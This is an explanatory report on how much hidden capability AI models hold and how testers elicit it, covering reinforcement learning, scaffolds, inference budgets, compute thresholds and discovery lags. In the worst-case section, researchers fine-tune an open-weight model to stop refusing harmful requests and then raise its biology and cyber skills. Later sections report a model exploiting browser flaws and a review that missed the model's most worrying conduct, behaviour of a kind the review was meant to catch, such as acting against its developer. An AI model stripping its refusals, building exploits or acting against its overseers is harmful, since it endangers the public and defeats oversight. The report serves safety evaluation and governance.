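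The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why elicitation is so easy to mistake for creation. Let p<sub>0</sub>(y|x) be the probability of a response before training, q(y|x) its probability afterwards, R(x,y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting. Training looks for the q that maximises

E<sub>q</sub>[R(x,y)] − β KL(q ‖ p<sub>0</sub>)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The exact solution is

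q(y|x) = p<sub>0</sub>(y|x) × e<sup>R(x,y)/β</sup> / Z

where Z rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 while a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.1, the factor for the right answer is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, and its probability rises from 1% to 99.6%. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, the probability rises only to 7%. If the right answer had started at one in a billion, even the weaker penalty would leave it at about 0.002%, and an answer that started at exactly zero would stay there. The jump from 1% to 99.6% would look like a new ability on a benchmark, but a tester who had run the old model on the question a few hundred times would almost certainly have seen the right answer.

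Some behaviour is out of reach, and more attempts hardly help. A long computer task, for example, may need many unlikely steps in a row, each depending on the one before. Li and Liu think reinforcement learning can create such abilities, but only when combined with something that opens up new routes, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information. If the old model gives the behaviour zero probability, the formula above no longer works, and the developer has to supply new information, for instance through more pre-training.

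The 29 school mathematics problems that Du and colleagues examined are a clear case of elicitation. The model got them wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most probable next token, and right afterwards. The team then let the old model answer each problem 64 times with some randomness. It solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, warns that a model with many attempts can reach a short answer by luck, and recommends checking the reasoning behind a sample of the successes. Even so, because the old model solved all 29 problems, the training had probably made rare successes common.

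Zhai and colleagues' search agent is harder to classify. They tested it on 100 questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a certain film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 and the trained one 81. The trained model solved five that the original never did and missed one that the original had solved. On a single attempt it was slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. In pure elicitation, the trained model should lead at one attempt and the original should catch up as attempts increase, but the opposite happened here.

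Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training extended what the model can do. They are right by Li and Liu's criterion with a budget of 64 attempts. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a question fails 64 times in a row more often than not, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the five questions. Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the improvement, a shift of probability towards strategies that the original model already had, points the same way. The numbers are also small, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On a set of mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other missed.

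Other experiments are similarly divided. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models catch up with their trained versions when given enough attempts, and that habits such as checking their work already exist before reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) reports an agent that did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and interprets this as a real extension of the model's abilities, though sixteen attempts would miss many rare successes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pre-training checkpoint without supervised fine-tuning first, and raised the score at both one attempt and 32.

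Differences in the tasks explain part of the disagreement. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning takes a model past what its base could do in 128 attempts only if pre-training covered the task thinly and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning can do this, because it depends on the state of the base model. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that a model could carry out every step of a task reliably and still learn nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never put the steps together. After a modest number of demonstrations of the whole task, reinforcement learning worked.

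Testers can therefore use repeated attempts to estimate, with little compute, what someone else's training might bring out. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that the more problems a base model solved within a given number of attempts, the more it generally solved after training, and suggests using that score to judge whether training is worthwhile. This method fails for abilities that need demonstrations or new ways of solving problems. The old model could fail a task in all 64 of a tester's attempts, and a company with the right data might still train it to succeed.

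### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much a developer's own post-training adds to a model and how much outsiders can add afterwards. It tested agents on 195 tasks from 12 groups, including programming, server repairs, a simple machine learning experiment, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

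With the same simple scaffold, GPT-4's base model scored 5% and the June 2023 version scored 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR's best agent gained about as much when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. OpenAI had in effect added a model generation's worth of performance on these tasks after pre-training ended.

METR then worked on the June version. It moved the agent to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool use, added tools for editing files, browsing and reading images, and used 8,947 human ratings to train the judge that chose among the agent's proposed actions. Together these changes added only eight points, which was not statistically significant because each success rate had a margin of about six points on either side. METR also ran two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, around the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's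 simplest scaffold, so a careless choice of scaffold could lower the success rate about as much as months of work on a good one would raise it.

The 26 points may be too high, since METR left out some groups of tasks on which a trial agent never succeeded, and this can exaggerate differences between agents. The eight points may be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and no direct access to the weights. The tasks also resembled work that OpenAI already trains for. Dangerous skills may be less similar to that work and leave more room for improvement.

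The experiment suggests that large gains after release are possible mainly for people with the weights, good training data and the equipment for reinforcement learning. The developer has all of these. Someone who steals the weights may also have the data and equipment, as may any well-funded company if the developer publishes the weights. An outside tester who works through the developer's interface can improve prompts and tools, but couldn't have reproduced the step from 5% to 30%. However, METR tested a single family of models with the techniques of 2023, and the developers soon found another large gain by training models to reason at length.

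### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Because a developer cannot take such a model back, OpenAI's staff tried to find out before the release how dangerous other people could make it. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an opponent with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

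The researchers took the role of this opponent, using OpenAI's strongest in-house reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Then they trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, with a computer terminal. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", the level beneath "Critical" in its safety rules.

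In biology the scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it was a point ahead. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity the training made hardly any difference, and the trained model stayed below o3. There were no refusals to remove, and the original model mostly failed because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, which its earlier general training had already targeted. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts added at most four percentage points. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

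Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have fallen short of the true worst case. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were basic, and more pre-training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. They also compared their specially trained model with rival open models that had not been trained this way, which understates what the rivals could do.

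METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted and another as partly addressed. OpenAI did not clearly explain what scores would make a model count as "High". It told METR that it had set such thresholds internally in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

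The review also points out that OpenAI did not ask METR to consider what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained the model at length for legitimate purposes and published the result. An attacker with little money could then build on training that the start-up had paid for.

### The growing cost of post-training

The assumption that further training takes little compute used to be sound. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, also reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that, until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute to pre-train most language models as to post-train them. It dates the change to around September 2024, when developers learned to scale up the reinforcement learning that produces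 reasoning models.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a rough calculation. A developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training would then account for about 9% of the total instead of 1%, with no increase in spending on it. Epoch AI believes this is why GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while outperforming it on many tasks.

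Developers did increase the spending. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale up the compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI thought this growth could not last much more than a year, because once post-training is a large part of the budget, tripling it means nearly tripling the whole budget.

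Analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis quotes no confirmation from OpenAI. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the software company Cursor, describes a programming model that went through 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pre-trained model. Cursor says that post-training used more compute than the original pre-training.

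Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor first continued pre-training on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own scaffold. Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into this additional work, though it had an interest in showing how much it had added to another company's model. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute on the model as Moonshot did.

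Some methods still use little compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning added 0.1% to the original training compute, and Zhai and colleagues needed only 200 questions. Further training can therefore use anywhere from a tiny fraction of the original run's compute to several times as much, so a legal rule that counts fine-tuning compute would cover projects like Cursor's but miss those like Toolformer's. Using more compute also produces a model less like the one first tested, so it would be a stretch to call Composer 2.5 a late discovery about Kimi K2.5.

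### Whether unused ability is growing

AI researchers disagree about whether developers now release models with more or less unused ability than GPT-4 had at its release. Some call this unused ability an overhang.

Some people expect the known abilities of existing models to keep growing, and they point to GPT-3, whose users found most of its known abilities only after its release. Companies now race to build the next model, which leaves less time for studying the current one, and few people go back to models that are no longer the best. People also tend to assume that an ability nobody has seen doesn't exist. Those who expect growth aren't persuaded by skeptics who can't name anything today's models could do with better handling, because nobody in 2020 could have named step-by-step prompting either. They say people will know much more about using today's models in three years.

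The opposing view is that the overhang has probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because large-scale reinforcement learning has drawn out most of the easily reached ability, at least on tasks like those used in training. Its proponents point out that METR's work on GPT-4 yielded far less than OpenAI's post-training had, and that models often fail for lack of understanding, which no scaffold can supply. They concede that messy real-world work, where no program can check the result, may be different. As a rough ceiling for such work, they propose assuming that better elicitation could bring the model up to its current performance on the kinds of task it was trained on. They also allow that someone who spent enormous sums running a model might get results that would otherwise be six to twelve months away.

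The evidence favours the second view for programming, where elaborate scaffolds now bring only small gains. Wallace and colleagues also gained little from further cybersecurity training on a model that had already had extensive general training. They gained much more in biology, which suggests that the overhang remains where developers have not trained a model intensively or have trained it to refuse.

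Reasoning models are the most awkward case for both sides. If SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-4o, the model still had room for 18 months of improvement when OpenAI finished pre-training it, and tests at the time showed little sign of this. But to the extent that reinforcement learning created the new skills rather than eliciting existing ones, GPT-4o never had them and its testers did not overlook anything.

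Critics of the proposed ceiling doubt that an estimate drawn from familiar tasks can rule out surprises on unfamiliar ones. They also expect current elicitation methods to become less effective as models advance. If that happens gradually, a tester would see only slightly disappointing scores and might attribute them to the model's limits.

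## Inference-time compute

Inference-time compute is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it. Testers usually measure it in dollars or in tokens, counting everything the model reads, its private reasoning and its answers. Even people who think the overhang has shrunk concede that a user who spent enormous sums on running a model might get results nobody has yet seen from it.

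### Three ways to spend more on a task

A user can let a single run go on longer. The model then writes more reasoning before it answers or, inside a scaffold, takes more steps. It rereads its working record at every step, so a long run can use tens of millions of tokens.

A user can also run a task many times from scratch and keep the best result. Each attempt starts with no record of the others, so the user needs a way to choose among the results, such as a test program, a vote or a judge model like those in Land's puzzle system.

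A user can also run many agents at once and have them divide up the work or exchange findings. This may finish a task sooner, but there is little evidence that it lets agents do harder tasks. The machine learning agents that Brilliantov and colleagues tested did worse when they could message one another. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a setup with subagents, lasting memory and a to-do list was no more accurate than a basic loop on an earlier set of open mathematical conjectures.

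Whether one long run beats many fresh starts depends on how the task is structured. Suppose a task has five steps, and each try at a step succeeds half the time. A model that notices a failed step and repeats it needs an average of ten tries at a step to finish, while one that must start over after every failure needs 62.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

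P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 92% in 50 and 99.4% in 100. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the model needs about 2,560 attempts to reach the same 92%.

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so treating it as the chance of success on each task gives the wrong prediction for repeated attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them.

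*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with data from small open models that attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, the chance of at least one success rose with repeated attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems rose much more slowly, because the models had a tiny chance of solving some of them. For example, if the chances of solving each problem in one attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). Raising the average success rate to 99% then takes 99 attempts, whereas a single problem with a 50% chance needs seven.

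Further attempts can therefore keep producing new solutions well past the point where a tester stopped. A tester who makes n attempts at each problem can't measure per-attempt chances of success much below 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the chances that are large enough to measure and to the number of problems with no successes, then using it to predict the effect of further attempts. On artificial data, where they knew the right answer, this cut the error in the estimated rate of improvement about tenfold.

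### When retrying does not help

The figure of 92% assumes a checker that reliably picks out the right answer. If the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a right answer and a 4.75% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The first answer to pass will then be right only about 51% of the time, however many attempts the user runs. Where no automatic check exists, people use majority votes or models trained to score answers. *Large Language Monkeys* found that these methods level off after several hundred attempts.

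In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, measured how much models benefit from learning whether their answers are right. The models could submit answers repeatedly within one run. In some runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in others only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

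Even the 9.3 points overstate what a user would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. A user without the answer key would have to guess which one to trust. When the team counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

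Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model lacks an idea the task requires. If it does, every attempt fails, and otherwise each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. A single attempt still has a 5% chance of success, as before, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is only about 50%, instead of 92%. On four of the five benchmarks, 92% to 100% of McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback ended because the model had given at least three equivalent answers in a row.

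Some tasks allow only one try, because a failure uses up the only sample or alerts the person on the other side. The chance of success stays at p unless the user can rehearse on a realistic copy. Extra computation helps in rehearsal, but only as far as the copy resembles the real task.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits repeated attempts because a computer can check a formal proof and a wrong one harms nobody. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the problems of Paul Erdős, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

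A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
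| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Extra attempts produced successes on problems 548 and 571, but not on most of the list. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures. If each attempt had had an independent 5% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about once in 7,000 times. Astra's average chance of success on these conjectures was therefore probably well below 5% at the budgets Epoch AI tried.

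An accounting error showed how much the budget alone can affect the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom tracked its spending using the prices of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Runs that appeared to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1 in this run at a true cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. The same run yields two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. The correction is imperfect because Astra could see the wrong spending figures and may have paced its work accordingly.

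The cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 in the fixed run to about $44,000 across all attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more produces more solutions, but the extra attempts followed no fixed plan, so their results don't show how the number of solutions grows with the budget. The scores probably also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages and the Lean version to 1.2 million lines.

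By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by any person or model, so it isn't evidence of what Astra itself could have done with more money. But it shows that a score of 3% in September was a poor guide to how soon solutions would appear.

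### Token budgets and cyber tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that the usual limits on test runs were hiding some of what recent models could do in cybersecurity. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the company Irregular separately ran similar tests. Until late 2025, most models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the typical token budget.

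The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost around $10 each on average and never more than $60. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

The token budget also changed the estimate of how fast AI is improving. AISI's published trend is based on tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks, because AISI has said that the longest task in its cyber suite is 12 hours long, which suggests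 that the figure is an extrapolation.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Models completed a simulated exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours only when their token limit was at least 30 million.

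Other fields respond very differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests commonly use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
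| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More tokens can help on the two programming tests, even though the gains shown here are small. Testers already give models large token budgets for this work, and AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%. The gains in the top two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

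Using ten short runs instead of one long run, with the same total compute, raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6% and on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. It added only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, so the HealthBench result assumes that someone can recognise the best of ten answers. Newer models generally gained less from using ten runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath than with one run.

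### A capability level needs a budget

These measurements describe a model's capability as a curve of success rate against budget, and a single test score is one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability, and people with more money can get a higher success rate from the same weights.

AISI gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a rule applies to any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time on some dangerous task. A tester who allows 2 million tokens would find the model below the threshold, and one who allows 50 million would find it above. If success rises evenly with each doubling of tokens, the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million. Both testers have measured correctly, but the rule doesn't specify a token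 budget, so it is unclear whether it applies to the model.

A well-funded user can raise the chance of success further by retrying. If each run has a 30% chance of success, ten independent runs will succeed at least once 97% of the time, and would cost about $100 at the average price AISI paid, about $10 a run. This works only if the task allows retries and the user can recognise success. The user also needs only one success on one task, while a tester has to cover the whole range of tasks. Five runs on each of 71 tasks, the size of AISI's cyber set in McFadyen and colleagues' study, would cost about $3,500 at the same price. Week-long tasks that use billions of tokens would cost far more.

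A complete threshold would therefore state the tokens or dollars per run, the number of runs and whether the model is told if its answers are right. Choosing these numbers is difficult. With an unlimited budget, a rule would cover weak models that succeed only after a huge number of attempts. With a budget fixed in dollars, the test would get stricter every year because the same money would buy more tokens. If the budget were fixed in tokens, ordinary users would eventually be able to exceed it as prices fell. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would find by adding compute until more of it no longer helps a model solve harder tasks.

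### Ord's argument against training-compute thresholds

The rules that use training compute as their trigger avoid all this testing, but they leave out inference. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could break the whole approach. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, starts from estimates that a tenfold increase in inference-time compute often improves performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Counting in orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten, this gives a rule of thumb:

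effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference-time compute

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below the thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in a US order that has since lapsed. If each tenfold increase in inference-time compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, a user who multiplies the model's inference-time compute by 10,000 makes it perform roughly like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), without further training.

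Adding inference to the compute total that the law counts would not easily fix the rule. Ord points out that a training threshold applies to a model, while a combined threshold would depend on how each user runs it. He suggests a lower threshold for models that developers have post-trained to benefit from heavy inference, but acknowledges that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) says that reinforcement learning mostly helps by letting models make productive use of longer reasoning. If so, much of the capability gained from that training appears only when someone pays for the extra tokens.

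Ord himself named the argument's main weakness, which is that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, and a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) builds a reply on this point. It compares published scores of many models and finds diminishing returns in every half-year period. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. The study comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on training compute thresholds, though the views are the author's own.

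The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which is almost exactly the inverse of Ord's factor of 0.7. The token counts behind the estimate, 1.6 million against 111,300 on a science exam, differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which would favour Ord slightly. The two sides still disagree about how far the exchange can go before it stops working.

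The evidence for a plateau is strongest on exam-style questions. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens models can usefully spend has generally grown over time. Smaller models seem to gain less from extra tokens on the tasks that matter most. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the one with nine times the training compute gained about five times as much per extra token on a hard scientific programming test, though the smaller one gained more on another benchmark. A training-compute threshold may therefore still exclude many models that could not become dangerous even with heavy inference.

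The computation needed for heavy inference also limits the danger. Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a capability that depends on heavy inference would spread slowly. This offers little protection against someone who needs only a few successes. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version, adds that heavy inference could make more models usable for that kind of misuse. It also uses more cautious wording, describing inference scaling as "potentially" undermining the thresholds.

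Inference prices are also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or about 27 by a different average that leaves out an outlying group. At the slower rate, a $10,000 task would cost $370 a year later. But these rates are for the cheapest model that reaches each score, and newer models are more efficient, so the cost of running a particular older model probably falls more slowly.

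Companies could limit how much computation any one customer buys, or check who is buying it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Limits on customers would also not cover the developer's own staff, who can use the company's chips, or anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

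## How long testers took to find out what models could do

Someone with a larger budget, a better scaffold or their own training data can get more out of a model than its first testers did. How much this matters depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed.

The discovery lag is the time between the day a model's weights first had an ability, under stated conditions, and the day someone first obtained a result that showed it:

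discovery lag = t<sub>found</sub> − t<sub>present</sub>

Testers took about two years to discover the effect of step-by-step prompting, counting from GPT-3's appearance in 2020 to the experiments of Kojima and colleagues. The public usually finds out later than testers do, because testers need time to write up a result and developers often withhold it until they release the model.

### Four models and their dates

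The lag between the end of training and the discovery of an ability is hard to measure. Each ability has its own lag, so a model such as GPT-3 has many. Developers seldom announce when training ended, and if they keep training between versions, there may be no single end date. Any average of known lags is also too short, because it leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet. An average calculated for GPT-3 in 2021 would have left out step-by-step reasoning.

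The table lists the dates for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic whose early tests caused difficulty or alarm.

| Model | End of training | First internal use | First outside test | Finding published | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2024, over about ten days (METR) | September 2024 | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | undisclosed | 24 February 2026 (early version) | by March 2026 (METR) | 7 April 2026 (Anthropic), April (AISI), May (METR) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners only |
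| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | undisclosed | by June 2026 (METR) | 26 June 2026 | by July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | training continued after release | before 6 August 2026, exact date undisclosed | before 1 September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 August 2026 ("cannot rule out"), 1 September (confirmed) | from 3 September 2026, in stages |

Nobody outside the companies can calculate a discovery lag from these dates, because no row gives the date when the model gained the capability. The nearest substitute is the 42 days between Anthropic's first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its public account of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The actual lag may have been longer if an earlier checkpoint already had the skill, or only days if the model gained it from training after 24 February.

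The missing dates of internal use for o1 and Sol hide how long staff had worked with those models before any outsider saw them.

### Ten days with o1

METR had about ten days to test models from OpenAI's o1 series, the company's first reasoning models, and could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. The models reasoned and planned well, but many of their runs failed for reasons that seemed to come from the setup, which testers call spurious failures. In a later example, GPT-5 made offers to an absent user while running in the Codex scaffold.

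A small amount of work on the scaffold raised o1's scores substantially, and METR still saw a high rate of failures afterward that it considered fixable. Scores were therefore still rising when testing ended, and METR could not tell how much higher they would go. The earlier experiment with GPT-4 had been more reassuring, since a much longer effort had added only eight points.

Some observers concluded that warnings based on such tests may come too late, because testers can need weeks to learn how to handle a new kind of model. Others doubted that connecting a model to existing test software and running it should take more than ten days. The o1 case is evidence against their objection, because although connecting a model is quick, software written for earlier models can make a new one look less capable than it is.

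METR's later tests of the full o1 were limited in a different way, because OpenAI supplied an earlier checkpoint and METR did not test the released version before it came out. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes also worked on a pre-release version. They described their findings as preliminary and partial, and warned that an updated version might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Some of what outsiders knew about o1 may therefore have been out of date on the day of its release, even if they had tested it well.

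### From internal use to announcement at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs during training led the company to expect that Mythos Preview would be strong, so it held the first usable version back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review, which it had not done with any earlier model. Reviewers looked for dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to act against the company's interests, and found no reason to stop. They missed the most worrying behaviour that staff later saw, which appeared only during monitored everyday use. Anthropic attributes this to the short review and the difficulty of imitating very long working sessions in a test.

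It is less clear when Anthropic recognised the model's skill at cyberattacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published on 7 April, describes what Anthropic had found "over the past month". In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had turned known browser flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

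In March, Anthropic was still telling readers that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This fairly described the best model the public could use, but Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since late February.

Existing tests could not show how large the change was. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, ten times out of ten. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. The team therefore asked the model to look for unreported flaws in real software, since it couldn't have memorised those in training. The team used the same simple scaffold as in earlier work, so the new weights probably account for most of the improvement. A further paper, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), followed on 22 May, more than six weeks after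 the announcement.

The outside results took longer to come out. METR evaluated an early version of the model in March, and in May it published a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR could not give a more exact figure because its tasks were too short for the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, had already described the task suite as nearly saturated.

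Anthropic admits that late in its evaluation it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. The *System Card* also records some ordinary faults that could have the same effect. A bug in Anthropic's research tests limited models to reading 200,000 tokens at once, even when they could handle a million. Cybench's grading had marked some successful answers as wrong. Anthropic corrected the scores, and the first correction did not change its earlier conclusions.

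The choice of scaffold, the software around the model, could matter more than either fault. In one research task, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark. The second result also beat the 399-fold speed-up that Mythos Preview reached with the standard scaffold.

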